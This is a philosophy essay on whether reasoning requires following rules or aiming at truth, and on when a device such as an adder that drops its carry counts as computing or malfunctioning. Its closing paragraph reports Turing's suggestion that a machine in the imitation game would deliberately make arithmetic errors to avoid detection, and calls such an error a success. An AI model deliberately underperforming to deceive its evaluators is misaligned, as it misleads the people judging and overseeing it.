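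In later work he used the same idea to explain how children learn to speak. Adults encourage utterances that fit the patterns of the language and discourage others. The adults follow rules for training a child, whereas the child at first only comes to speak as the rules require. Children often learn times tables this way. A class chants "seven sixes are forty-two" until the answer comes automatically, and the teacher corrects anyone who says 43. A child who later answers 42 needn't be consulting a rule, but she gives that answer because the training favoured correct ones.

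By this measure the pupil's 42 is at least pattern-governed, and when she checks her work she also follows a rule. Repetition shaped the actor's performance too, but the pattern it followed was the script. The calculator learned nothing, but its answers are correct because its designers built it to follow the pattern of correct products, so it is closer to the pupil than to the actor.

Pattern-governed behaviour doesn't require its producer to have attitudes, so the idea can apply to a trained language model, even one that critics accuse of only conforming to patterns. It still matters which pattern the training favoured. A reward for correct final answers, like the one DeepSeek used, selects steps only through their effect on the answer, so it doesn't necessarily favour steps that are themselves correct.

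### Rules in the architecture

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) want an account of inference that psychologists can use, including for fast and unconscious inferences. They describe a man so absorbed in a book that he doesn't consciously notice the front door opening. A moment later he believes his roommate is home. His landlord opens the door more often than she does, so association alone should have suggested the landlord. But he knows the landlord is abroad, and he seems to have used this knowledge without being aware of it.

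They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to be aware of it. This made it easier for them to respond to "q". Seeing "q" briefly did not have the same effect on their response to "p". An association formed by seeing both in the first statement would probably have worked in both directions. The result suggests that modus ponens can operate without anyone taking the premises to support the conclusion.

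Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call the basic case a bare inferential transition. A transition from one mental representation to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

- both representations have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence does and a picture doesn't;
- a rule built into the system's architecture connects them because of that structure;
- no other factor intervenes to produce the transition.

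A rule is built into a system if any representation that fits the rule's first half leads the system to produce one that fits the second half, unless something such as limited memory or brain damage interferes. For instance, someone who thinks that Bertha is a brown cow will go on to think that Bertha is a cow. For the transition to be an inference, the rule must also be logical, meaning it applies whatever the thoughts are about. If engineers built a system to go from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet", that transition would depend on a rule but would not be an inference.

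This avoids Carroll's regress, because the system doesn't have to represent the rule. It also differs from merely conforming to a rule. Someone may associate three thoughts that happen to have the form of modus ponens, and pass from the first two to the third without the rule playing any part. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest telling inference from association by what would stop a person from moving from one thought to the other. A person who learns that bananas are red, and that she was the victim of a prank, will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. An association weakens only if the two things repeatedly occur apart, so argument doesn't break it.

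Counting correct outputs is a much poorer test, because a mind can have a rule built in and still make frequent errors for other reasons, or usually conform to a rule it doesn't have. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for something like Boghossian's taking in what they call rich inferential transitions, which the thinker is disposed to endorse with a "therefore". A logician who rejects modus ponens in her theories may still use it in bare transitions every day.

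The pupil makes bare inferential transitions whenever the structure of her thoughts causes her steps, though recalling 42 for 7 × 6 may be mere association. The actor doesn't make them by reciting. The calculator has built-in rules that are sensitive to the order of digits, so it comes closer to inferring on this account than on Wright's or Broome's. But its rules are arithmetical rather than logical, and its internal states aren't thoughts. A language model would need structured representations of its own, but no attitude to the rules or to correctness. Well-formed sentences in its output don't show that it has such representations.

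Laukaityte and Colombo go further in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, a summary of their work published in October 2025. They point out that psychologists describe perception as inference, and that biologists say individual cells infer the structure of their surroundings. They define inference as a transition from input and current representations to an output representation that we can evaluate as more or less rational, in the context of information relevant to an organism. It doesn't require consciousness, language or a mental logic like the one Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe. Rationality here includes speed, economy and usefulness in a particular environment. Cells, brains and "potentially certain artificial systems" could all make inferences in this sense.

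One objection is that the definition includes too much. Laukaityte and Colombo reply that there is probably a continuum from purely causal transitions to conscious reasoning in words, so we should not expect a sharp boundary between association and inference. Paul Bello, commenting on their summary, doubts that a single scale can capture the difference between deliberate reasoning and what happens in unconscious subsystems, because he thinks they depend on different capacities. The continuum seems plausible for toddlers and apes, but it gives little guidance about a new kind of machine. Almost any device that turns inputs into outputs can be evaluated by some external standard, so whether the definition is too broad depends largely on what counts as a representation and as information relevant to an organism.

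The pupil clearly makes inferences on this definition. The actor's move from cue to line may be a useful transition between representations, but if it is an inference, it is about what to say next, not the product of 47 and 36. A calculator is harder to classify because its states represent numbers to its users, but the results matter only to those users. A language model raises the same difficulty, although the definition allows it to qualify without beliefs about its premises or a conscious sense that a step is right.

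## Must a reasoner aim at getting things right?

McHugh and Way think that reasoning has a constitutive aim, which is to get things right. They agree with Broome that reasoning involves following rules for getting from some attitudes to others, but they think that someone who follows such a rule without caring whether it leads her to the truth needn't be reasoning.

They use "reasoning" to mean a conscious, active process that changes what a person believes or intends. This excludes automatic processing in the brain. It also excludes an argument on a page, which they treat as an abstract object that can model some features of the psychological process.

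### Rules one can follow without reasoning

McHugh and Way test Broome's account with four peculiar rules:

- **R1:** whenever a thought occurs to you, believe it.
- **R2:** whenever you believe something, form the intention to murder everyone.
- **R3:** whenever you have any attitude to the thought that there is a spider around, drop that attitude.
- **R4:** if you believe that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it is, believe that you hear trumpets.

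R3 might be useful to someone who fears spiders, since it could spare her a panic. R4 comes from Broome himself, who accepts that someone who derives the belief about trumpets this way is reasoning. McHugh and Way disagree, because she could follow R4 while knowing that the weather has nothing to do with trumpets. They think that whether she is reasoning depends on whether she is trying to get a true belief or, for example, just amusing herself.

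People also reason by bad rules, so the badness of these rules doesn't explain why following them isn't reasoning. Someone may think that if Jane had a beer there are none left, find that there are none left, and conclude that Jane had a beer. This is a fallacy, called affirming the consequent, but the person is still reasoning. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood describes reasoning as a response to mental states that make a new belief or intention rational. McHugh and Way object that this fits only good reasoning. Wedgwood's account therefore excludes too much, while Broome's counts some things as reasoning that aren't. Requiring a reasoner to aim at getting things right would draw the line in a better place, because people can pursue that aim badly.

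McHugh and Way call an attitude *fitting* if its object meets the standard for that kind of attitude. It is fitting to fear a charging tiger, but not a kitten. An intention is fitting if the action is worth choosing, and a belief is fitting if it is true. On their view, reasoning in general aims at fitting attitudes, so reasoning about what to believe aims at true beliefs.

They give three reasons for thinking that this aim must actually regulate reasoning, as the aim of providing shelter regulates house-building. First, people can't be indifferent to the standards of good reasoning while they reason. Second, in the clearest cases, people begin with a question and are plainly trying to answer it correctly. Third, even without a question, reasoning has a direction that drifting from thought to thought lacks, which helps explain why reasoning stops where it does.

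Good reasoning can aim at true beliefs without always reaching one. In *What is Good Reasoning?*, McHugh and Way (2016) borrow Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink gin, believes that his glass contains gin, and so intends to take a sip. The glass contains petrol, but his reasoning is still good because it is of a kind that leads from fitting attitudes to further fitting attitudes, other things being equal.

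They also distinguish a good step from a competent reasoner. Suppose someone believes that it's sunny, and that the match will go ahead if it's sunny, and concludes that the match will go ahead. Her step has the form of modus ponens. But she may be guided by a pattern John Turri named "modus profusus", which goes from any two beliefs to any third. In that case she has made a correct step without reasoning competently, and someone who read only her three sentences couldn't tell.

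### How can an aim guide each step?

According to McHugh and Way, people who follow ordinary rules of reasoning are also following what they call the General Rule: "In revising your attitudes, get fitting attitudes and not unfitting ones!" The rule applies only when someone revises her beliefs, so it doesn't require her to revise them or to collect as many true beliefs as possible.

Their evidence for the General Rule is that people stop following the ordinary rules when these would lead them to make mistakes. One ordinary rule is to believe what people tell you. If Joe says the shop is open, you will normally believe him, but not if you think he is a liar. A promise to meet Jenny for lunch normally leads you to intend to meet her, but not if you believe that keeping it would mean leaving someone to die. Philosophers say that the further belief in each case *defeats* the step. Someone who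 merely had the habit of going from "Joe said so" to "it is so" would have no reason to make an exception for liars.

People also reason backwards. Suppose you believe p, and that if p then q, but q seems very improbable to you. You may give up one of those beliefs instead of accepting q. The pupil from the opening example would do this if she carelessly wrote 47 × 30 = 14,100, added 282 and got 14,382. She knows that 50 × 40 is only 2,000, so she would doubt the multiplication rather than accept the total. If she only followed the rules of addition, she would accept it.

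McHugh and Way add that someone who realizes that affirming the consequent is a fallacy will stop doing it, at least while she bears this in mind. If she knowingly carried on, it would be hard to see what she was doing as reasoning. So a further disposition typically controls even a bad habit of reasoning, and tends to correct it when the person notices that it leads to falsehoods.

They think the aim can work in this way without a belief about means and ends. Using such a belief would require earlier reasoning. The pupil's sensitivity to what preserves truth shows in which rules she is willing to follow and when she abandons them. This sensitivity is imperfect, so she can have the aim and still make mistakes.

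This idea of sensitivity doesn't seem to require consciousness, although McHugh and Way limit their account to conscious reasoning. *Who is a Reasoner?*, a paper forthcoming in *Inquiry*, criticizes that limit. It cites an experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult switch on a light panel with her head. The infants copied this method if her hands had been free, but not if they had been occupied. They seem to have worked out whether using the head was necessary, though they probably weren't aware of every step. If they were reasoning, a regulating aim could explain their reasoning at least as well as a conscious one.

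### Reasoning in a way one believes to be bad

The account also has to explain what is wrong with the thought that seemed to favour Boghossian's taking condition: "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain doesn't support that conclusion." McHugh and Way's explanation is that a person who thinks this wants a true belief but knowingly uses an unreliable means of getting one. If this is right, the thought is no reason to accept the condition.

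In *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, Hlobil (2018) replies that this doesn't explain enough. Someone who expects tails because the last five tosses came up heads is irrational, but she may notice nothing wrong. The thought about the streets is worse, because nobody can consciously think it without noticing a clash. Hlobil calls only this second kind of irrationality "absurd", and he wants an explanation of the absurdity.

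He then asks what having an aim amounts to for McHugh and Way. As he reconstructs it, a person is disposed to make certain steps, and a higher-order disposition tends to adjust the first so that the steps lead to true beliefs. But vision works like this too. People who wear glasses that turn the world upside down begin to see it the right way up again after several days. Their visual impressions are disposed to be accurate, and a further disposition corrects them when they aren't. Yet an illusion that persists after someone has measured the lines is not absurd, as Hlobil also pointed out against Broome. If a self-correcting disposition were enough to explain why the thought about the streets is absurd, the illusion should be absurd too.

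Hlobil also rejects McHugh and Way's use of carrying out an intention as an example of how an aim can guide people without reasoning. When he raises his arm, the aim of raising it guides the contractions of his muscles. But he could have false beliefs about which muscles raise an arm, and so think, without absurdity, that contracting these ones was a poor way to do it.

McHugh and Way might answer that reasoning, unlike vision, is something a person does consciously and actively by following a rule. Hlobil thinks that appealing to consciousness doesn't help, because people are conscious of visual illusions too. Hlobil also argues that if actively following a rule means seeing it as a way to achieve one's aim, then the reasoner must represent her steps as good ones. McHugh and Way want to avoid this requirement, which is close to Boghossian's condition.

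This is a strong objection to the claim that the aim explains the absurdity, but a much weaker one to the claim that reasoning has a regulating aim, which could be true even if the absurdity had some other source. Hlobil concludes only that McHugh and Way's claim to have an alternative explanation is premature.

### Winifred and the gin

A more radical objection is that nobody aims at the truth in drawing a conclusion. Vermaire (2024), in *Judgment's aimless heart*, an article in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, argues for this from two premises. In slightly simplified form, they are:

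1. If someone rationally does one thing with the aim of doing another, she does it because she represents it as a means to the other.
2. When someone infers a conclusion, she does not infer it because she represents believing that conclusion as a means to believing the truth.

It follows that someone who infers a conclusion doesn't rationally aim at believing the truth in inferring it. "Represents" here covers a degree of confidence or an intuition as well as full belief, whether or not the person is conscious of it.

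Vermaire supports the first premise with the example of an auction. You raise your hand to place a bid. Raising it also burns calories, which you may generally want to do, and it may help a long-lost twin across the room recognize you. Your aim is to bid, since you raised your hand because you thought it was a way to bid. You aren't aiming to help your twin recognize you, because you have no idea that she is there. Nor are you aiming to burn calories, even if you know that you are doing so, because that isn't why you raised your hand.

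The second premise concerns his friend Winifred, whom he asks to pick up some gin for a dinner party. She thinks:

(1) Today is Sunday.  
(2) The shops here aren't allowed to sell alcohol on Sundays.  
(3) So I can't get gin today.

Her premises are about the day of the week and the habits of shops. Neither is about her own beliefs or how to get true ones, and Vermaire argues that a premise about those things couldn't have led her to the conclusion anyway. She would already have to think that she can't buy gin before she could regard believing it as a way of believing the truth. She comes to think so only by making the inference, so that thought can't be her reason for making it.

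Suppose we give her the missing belief all the same, and place it between (2) and (3):

(2a) Believing that I can't get gin today is a means to believing the truth.

She can now aim at the truth when she moves to (3). But she wasn't born believing (2a), so she must have arrived at it on the way. If she aimed at the truth in doing so, the first premise of Vermaire's argument requires another belief, that believing (2a) is a means to believing the truth. She must have arrived at that belief too, and so on without end. If she didn't, she still took the important step without aiming at the truth, just slightly earlier.

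A general belief about logic doesn't stop the regress. Even if Winifred has thought for years that believing whatever follows by modus ponens is a good way to believe truths, she still has to form the specific belief that she should now believe she can't buy gin, and that step raises the same problem. Replacing the belief in (2a) with an intuition doesn't help, since she has to form the intuition too. Vermaire also considers a low degree of confidence that she might have had all along. Since one day in seven is a Sunday, this might be a confidence of 1/7 that she would believe something true if she believed she can't buy gin. But then she would have a confidence of 6/7 in the opposite belief, and would choose that one as her means to the truth.

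The argument resembles Carroll's regress, but it applies specifically to truth. If an eccentric billionaire offered you a fortune for believing in an afterlife, you could see that belief as a means to wealth without yet holding it, but you couldn't see it as a means to the truth without already holding it. Vermaire notes that McGrath has raised a similar objection about aims in general. In *A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment*, McGrath asks whether people judge with any aim at all.

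Vermaire's conclusion applies only to inference, by which he means the final step to a new belief. He insists that people aim at the truth in much of what surrounds that step. A reporter who meets her source to find out how much the governor knew can regard the meeting as a means to the truth without yet having any view about the governor. Likewise, someone doing her maths homework cross-multiplies because she thinks it is a good way to find x. Winifred, too, aims at the truth when she asks herself about the gin and double-checks that it really is Sunday.

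He also accepts that things can have functions without representing anything. A gallbladder releases bile to aid digestion, and a houseplant turns towards the sun to catch more light. Our judgments may likewise have inherited a function from natural selection, but his argument is only about the aims of agents.

On this account, the pupil aims at the truth when she decides to split 36 into 30 and 6 and when she checks her work. But when she accepts that the two products add up to 1692, she is responding directly to the numbers rather than acting on an aim.

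### Can a disposition be an aim?

McHugh and Way deny Vermaire's first premise because they think a person can have an aim just by being sensitive in the right way. Vermaire finds this implausible. A window is disposed to shatter when something hits it, and he is disposed to feel drowsy when he inhales chloroform, but neither disposition is an aim. Adding a higher-order disposition wouldn't make it one. If he became more sensitive to chloroform over the years, his drowsiness would track it more reliably but would be no more purposeful.

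He also argues that such a thin aim can't explain what philosophers wanted an aim at truth to explain: why people can't believe things at will, why false beliefs are incorrect, and why evidence makes beliefs rational. A mere tendency to believe truths doesn't make false beliefs incorrect, just as a tendency to get drowsy doesn't make it incorrect to stay awake.

Horst, in *How Reasoning Aims at Truth*, shares the worry about dispositions but still holds that reasoning aims at truth. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't aim to. In Horst's view, a thing aims at a result if the result both sets a standard for what the thing does and explains why it does it. A disposition can set a standard of a sort, because sugar can dissolve completely or only in part. But it doesn't fully explain why the sugar dissolves, since somebody has to put the sugar in the water.

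Horst thinks the power to reason is different. A person's belief that p prompts her to infer q, and believing p is already an exercise of the same power. For instance, to believe that tomatoes are red, someone must be able to infer that they are coloured. If she couldn't, we would doubt that she had the belief. Horst calls this kind of power *self-actualizing* because nothing outside it has to set it off. Its standard of success is truth, and it fully explains its own exercises, so reasoning meets both of his conditions for having an aim. This aim doesn't depend on an intention, so it doesn't lead to a regress.

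Vermaire doubts that any power explains so much. If he sees a chipmunk and infers that there is a mammal in front of him, the chipmunk has to be part of the explanation. More importantly, he doesn't see why a full explanation should matter. Horst's own example of an aim is the intention to climb Everest, which explains why someone flies to Nepal. But that intention isn't a full explanation either, since something outside it explains why she formed it and how she knew where to fly. If having an aim requires a full explanation, intentions don't provide aims, but if a partial explanation is enough, dispositions qualify again. I find this dilemma convincing. Horst's account also makes the aim depend on a disputed theory about the unity of belief and reasoning.

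McHugh and Way's best answer is probably that Vermaire's examples leave out correction. If the chloroform failed to make the man drowsy, he wouldn't find out what had gone wrong and try another way. The pupil does something like this when her total looks too large. Vermaire replies that a reasoner who "sees" that a rule is leading her astray has a belief about means and ends after all. But she doesn't need such a belief. Suppose Winifred suddenly remembers that the law on Sunday sales changed last month. She drops her conclusion because of what she now believes about the law, without thinking about how to get true beliefs, so she can correct her reasoning without starting the regress.

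This answer has a drawback. Horst suspects that any explanation of how correcting a belief differs from merely changing it must already assume an aim at truth. One could describe correction in purely causal terms, as engineers do with a thermostat, but then a thermostat has a regulating aim too. Such a modest aim may distinguish reasoning from drifting thoughts or from following R4 as a joke. But it doesn't explain why a person ought to follow the evidence, so Vermaire's complaint about explanatory work still stands.

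### Four harder cases

People often produce arguments without trying to establish that the conclusion is true. Reasoning from a supposition is the most familiar case. To prove that there is no largest whole number, a mathematician supposes there is one and adds 1 to it. The result is a larger whole number, which contradicts the supposition. She believes neither the supposition nor what she infers from it, and she is hoping for a contradiction.

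McHugh and Way answer that such reasoning usually ends in a belief, in this case that there is no largest whole number, and that the whole procedure aims at the truth of that belief. The steps in between must also meet a standard, which is to fit the situation in which the supposition is true. Vermaire's argument concerns steps to new beliefs, so it applies directly only to the last step. He can say that the mathematician chose her supposition to find out the truth, and then drew the final conclusion without that aim. Both accounts count her as reasoning.

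A lawyer's brief is different because the lawyer may never come to believe its conclusion. Suppose she thinks that her client is guilty and that the witness had an excellent view, but she writes that the witness stood 80 metres away in poor light, so the identification is unreliable. If she were inferring, she would be in the absurd position that Hlobil describes. But she feels no clash, which suggests that writing "so" is not the same as drawing a conclusion. On McHugh and Way's account, she is reasoning instead about what will persuade the court, and she needs true beliefs about that. Vermaire could agree that the lawyer aims at the truth about the court when she does her research, but aims to win when she writes the brief.

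The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose that human reasoning has the mainly social function of exchanging arguments. If so, a lawyer might seem a more typical reasoner than a mathematician. McHugh and Way reply that this proposal is best understood as a claim about how human reasoning evolved. If persuasion also set the standard for good reasoning, it would be hard to see why a biased but persuasive argument should count as bad.

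A logic student may be asked what follows from "All cats are fish" and "Tibbles is a cat". She writes "Tibbles is a fish" without believing it, but she comes to believe that it follows from the other two sentences, and she would cross it out if she noticed that it didn't. McHugh and Way would count this as reasoning even if she only wants a good mark, because she is trying to get the mark by being right. Vermaire would say much the same about her efforts to find the answer, but not about the moment when she accepts it. On either account, a student who copies the answer from the board without thinking about it isn't reasoning about Tibbles.

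Rationalizing a wish is the hardest case for McHugh and Way. A man wants to believe that he can afford a new car. He tells himself that it will save him money on repairs, and when his wife shows him that it won't, he decides that it will save on petrol instead. He corrects his reasons but never his conclusion. His thinking seems to be directed at the belief he wants, much as the bribed chess player's moves are directed at losing.

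McHugh and Way allow for biased reasoning, provided that the person isn't aware of the bias as he reasons. They could add that the man cares whether each reason is true, since he gives up the one about repairs. But it is doubtful whether an aim at truth regulates his thinking as a whole, and this may be a matter of degree. Vermaire can describe the case more easily. The man's search for reasons aims at comfort. The final step has no aim, but it responds to what looks to him like evidence, so he has to find some before he can believe what he wants.

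### What the missing aim rules out

If McHugh and Way are right, a process that doesn't aim at correctness in any sense isn't reasoning, however good its steps are. But the aim only has to regulate the process, so a person who never thinks about truth, and has no view about how to reach it, can still reason if she would notice and correct her errors. Horst's account also excludes a process without this aim, but on the grounds that it lacks the right kind of power.

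If Vermaire is right, a process that doesn't aim at correctness can't be inquiry or a deliberate effort to find an answer, but it can still be inference, because no inference has that aim. Even then, the actor and the decorator don't count as reasoning about 47 × 36. Vermaire still requires a reasoner to come to believe that the product is 1692 because he believes the lines above it, and neither of them does.

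An account of reasoning can also keep a standard of correctness without requiring an aim. In *The norm of reasoning*, Hofmann holds that reasoning is by nature subject to a norm of responding to sufficient reasons. Reasoning that violates the norm is still reasoning, just as a false belief is still a belief. Hofmann sometimes speaks of what reasoning aims at, but his account needs only the norm. The norm applies to inferences that result in an attitude someone can hold for a reason, such as a belief or an intention. If that is right, whether a sequence of written steps counts as reasoning depends on whether its producer has such attitudes and bases one on another.

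## Is it computation if nothing aims at the correct result?

A pocket calculator has no attitudes and doesn't try to get anything right, so most of the accounts of reasoning considered so far exclude it. Yet almost everyone says that calculators calculate. Perhaps people are speaking loosely, or perhaps calculating requires less than reasoning does. Most theories of computation support the second view, but they differ on what calculating does require.

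### The clerk and his book of rules

In the 1930s, when the mathematician Alan Turing worked out the modern idea of computation, a computer was a person who did sums for a living. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), Turing argued that if rules determine each state of such a person's work from the previous one, a machine could write out the same sequence of states. In a passage that Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) quotes, he imagines a computer who leaves a note explaining how to continue the work. Each note must enable the computer to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols already written completely determine how far the computation has got, so a stranger could continue the work from them.

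Turing (1950) returned to the human computer in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The human computer follows a book of rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The book changes when he starts a new job. In an electronic computer, a table of instructions in memory replaces the book, and a control unit makes the machine carry out the instructions in the right order. Turing compares one kind of instruction to a notice in a hallway. Tommy's mother wants him to call at the cobbler's every morning until her shoes are ready, so she puts up a notice that he will see whenever he leaves for school, and he can do what it says without caring about the shoes.

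Logicians call a method "effective" if a clerk like this could carry it out. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* quotes the philosopher Jack Copeland's conditions for this. A person must be able to carry out the method with only paper and pencil, and it must demand "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity". If the person makes no errors, the method must also produce the desired result in a finite number of steps. But the clerk doesn't have to be the one who desires that result.

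Suppose a misprint in the book leaves out the instruction to carry. The clerk adds 47 and 36, writes 73, and has followed the printed instructions exactly. He is trying to follow the book, and would go back if he noticed he had skipped a line. But he isn't aiming at the right total, and he may not even know that the rules are for adding.

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who discussed these ideas with Turing, wrote of Turing's machines, "These are humans who calculate." Floyd (2019), in *Teaching and learning with Wittgenstein and Turing*, takes this to mean that Turing's model was a person mechanically following a rule step by step. An actual machine doesn't even try to follow its instructions, as that person does, so something else has to determine which rules it is carrying out.

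### An adder that drops the carry

Imagine an electronic adder that adds two numbers of up to two digits each, column by column, but never carries. Given 47 and 36, it adds 7 and 6 to get 13 and shows only the 3. It then adds 4 and 3 to get 7, so the display reads 73 instead of 83.

We can describe this device as adding badly, or as correctly performing a different operation, addition without carrying, which we can write as ⊕. Each digit of x ⊕ y is the last digit of the sum of the corresponding digits of x and y, so 73 is the correct answer to 47 ⊕ 36. Cipher clerks in the Second World War used this operation to disguise coded messages, and the recipients could undo it one digit at a time.

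The two operations agree whenever every column adds up to less than 10. That happens for 3,025 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99. Someone who tried only sums such as 42 + 36 would never discover that the device wasn't adding normally.

### Matching physical states to formal ones

The simplest theory is that a physical system computes a function if its states can be matched with the states of a formal system so that the changes in one mirror the changes in the other. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, writes one version of this condition as

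G(o(a, b)) = p(G(a), G(b)).

Here a and b are physical states, such as the positions of switches, and G translates physical states into numbers. The letter o stands for what the device does to a and b, and p for an arithmetic operation. Running the device and translating the result must give the same number as translating a and b and applying p to those numbers.

If p is ⊕, the equation holds for every pair of inputs. If p is ordinary addition, it fails for 47 and 36, because the left side is 73 and the right side is 83. Translating the display "73" as 83 wouldn't help, since the adder also shows 73 for 42 + 31, which is correct. On this mapping account, the adder correctly computes ⊕, and if another wire broke, it would correctly compute some other function. We can therefore use the account to describe what the device does, but not to establish that it has gone wrong.

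It also risks counting far too much as computation. If the mapping only has to fit what happens on one occasion, a stone warming in the sun could add 47 and 36. We could label its first state "47 + 36", a later state "carry 1" and its last state "83". Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued along these general lines that a bare mapping makes computation trivial. Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, responds that computing requires a particular kind of modelling relationship between a device and an algorithm. The main difficulty is separating this standard kind from the nonstandard kinds under which the stone would count as computing.

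### What would have happened otherwise

Causes are one way to exclude the stone. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the physical device and the algorithm as causal models. Such a model consists of variables and a mechanism that sets the value of each one from the values of others. Researchers can intervene on it by fixing a variable at some value and letting everything else run. The device implements the algorithm only if interventions on the two have matching effects:

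τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

L is the low-level system, here the circuit, and H is the high-level algorithm. An intervention on the circuit is written i, the corresponding intervention on the algorithm is ω(i), and τ translates the circuit's states into the algorithm's. The algorithm has to predict what the circuit would do if someone intervened on its parts.

The ordinary method of addition has a variable for the carry, which is 1 if the units add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Suppose a technician gives a working adder 42 + 36 but forces its carry signal to 1. The display will change from 78 to 88. If she does the same to the faulty adder, in which the wire from the carry signal to the tens column is cut, it will still show 78. So the faulty adder isn't using the ordinary method even when its answer is right. The stone isn't using it either, because nothing suggests that changing its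 "carry" state would change its last state in the way the method requires.

Geiger and colleagues apply the test to neural networks that judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. For instance, a pair of matching shapes and a pair of matching faces both show sameness. A natural algorithm compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier work found that a trained network implemented this algorithm. Its intermediate results weren't in separate groups of units, and the researchers found them only after mathematically rotating the space that described the units' activity.

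Allowing such redescriptions brings back the problem of triviality. Geiger and colleagues report that Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved, under some modest assumptions, that a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it if any redescription is allowed. One assumption is that the network already gives the right outputs, so the result doesn't make the faulty adder count as an adder. But it does make it harder to say which method a working adder uses. Geiger and colleagues think this matters little if we want to explain only one precisely defined behaviour. To predict what a system will do with new inputs, we need a description that fits how the system itself works.

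This account allows for some errors. In a normal adder, the carry signal represents that the units came to 10 or more, because it carries that information, the tens column uses it, and it can be wrong. If a loose wire occasionally interrupts the signal, we can call 73 a slip by a device that normally adds. If the wire is permanently cut, the device no longer uses the signal, and its causal structure is that of ⊕. The account gives no further reason to call this a fault. Even the occasional slip counts as an error only if we take the task to be addition.

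### What the adder is for

In *Physical Computation* (2015), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism that has the function of manipulating things such as voltages or digits according to a rule. The rule depends on differences between these things, not on what they are made of, so the same computation could use voltages, gears or beads. A mechanism has a function, roughly, if it regularly contributes to the goals of living things, including the people who make and use machines.

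If the makers and users of the adder need it to produce sums, it has the function of adding, and 73 is a miscomputation. An identical device built for cipher clerks would be working perfectly. This view gives the answer engineers would expect, and it excludes the stone, which has no purpose. However, it also means testing every part of two devices may not reveal which one is broken.

Joe Dewhurst, in *Computing Mechanisms Without Proper Functions* (2018), tries to keep the mechanisms without functions of this kind. He argues that a mechanism has the function of computing something only relative to an explanatory perspective. The physical structure limits the available perspectives, so nobody could reasonably describe our device as a multiplier. But an accountant explaining why her totals are wrong can describe it as a faulty adder, and a cipher clerk can describe it as a good device for ⊕.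 Nothing beyond their perspectives makes one description correct and the other incorrect.

Dewhurst's view doesn't require an account of where functions come from, and it fits how people adapt old machines to new uses. Its disadvantage is that whether the adder is broken depends partly on who is explaining it. Piccinini's view is more natural for a device with a clear history, but the two views differ less when a device's makers and users want different things.

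### Who decides what counts as a fault?

For Turner, the deciding factor is a specification, a description that someone treats as the standard for a program or device. His example is a short program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. The program divides one number by the other, replaces the pair with the divisor and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. For 48 and 36, the first remainder is 12, and dividing 36 by 12 leaves no remainder, so the answer is 12.

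The definition of a greatest common divisor becomes a specification only when someone decides that a program has to satisfy it. If the program then gives a wrong answer, the programmer keeps the definition and changes the program. But suppose someone finds the program on a piece of paper, runs it on several inputs and guesses that it finds greatest common divisors. The same definition is now her theory of what the program does, and if the program gives an unexpected answer, she revises the theory.

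The same applies to the adder. A shopkeeper who ordered an adding machine will send it back when it shows 73. Someone who finds it in a drawer, without knowing what it was for, will change "it adds" in her notebook to "it adds without carrying". Both have found the same mismatch between the description and the device, and they differ only in which one they would change.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke gives an argument that seems to make something like a specification unavoidable. He invents a function called "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, her past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition. Kripke argues that building a machine to embody the function she meant would not settle the matter, because any machine is finite and will give only finitely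 many answers before it wears out. Saying that it would have gone on adding if it hadn't broken down assumes that we already know what counts as breaking down. A designer might have planned to make use of melting wires or slipping gears, so whether the machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended.

Causal abstraction partly answers Kripke. A technician who examined each part of a working adder would find nothing that checked whether a number was below 57, so she would have evidence against quus that no list of answers could provide. But if she examined the adder with the cut wire, she would find a device for ⊕, and she couldn't tell from her measurements whether the cut was an accident. Kripke is right that the standard for a malfunction has to come from somewhere other than those measurements.

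But Kripke's sceptic, who began by asking what makes it true that a person means addition and not quus, can ask the same about the designer. A specification explains why the machine is faulty only if the specification's author already had words or intentions with a definite meaning. Engineers can take that meaning for granted, but Turner's account doesn't explain it, so it doesn't answer Kripke's deeper question.

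Floyd thinks Wittgenstein's remarks about machines are a warning about how people talk. She disagrees with Kripke and others who read them as an attack on the theory that mental states are functional states. We say that a machine "has" certain possible movements, and then imagine an ideally rigid machine that already contains them all, although real parts can bend or melt. Asking which function the adder "really" computes, apart from anything people do with it, may involve a similar mistake.

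### Several ways to get 73

Turing distinguished two kinds of machine error. An *error of functioning* occurs when a physical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Abstract machines can't make such errors, because they are mathematical fictions with no physical parts. An *error of conclusion* can occur only when the machine's output has a meaning. A machine that only typed "0 = 1" would make one every time, even if it was working as designed.

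If a wire in our adder has melted, 73 is an error of functioning, and it is also an error of conclusion if we read the display as a sum. If the designer forgot to include the wire, the adder may be doing just what her diagram specifies. In that case, 73 is still an error of conclusion but not an error of functioning.

A sample exchange in Turing's paper contains a mistake of the same type. In his imitation game, an interrogator puts written questions to a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. The interrogator in the sample asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. The correct sum is 105721, and forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds would produce this error. Turing doesn't comment on it there, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect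 accuracy would give it away, so the wrong sum would be a success for such a machine.

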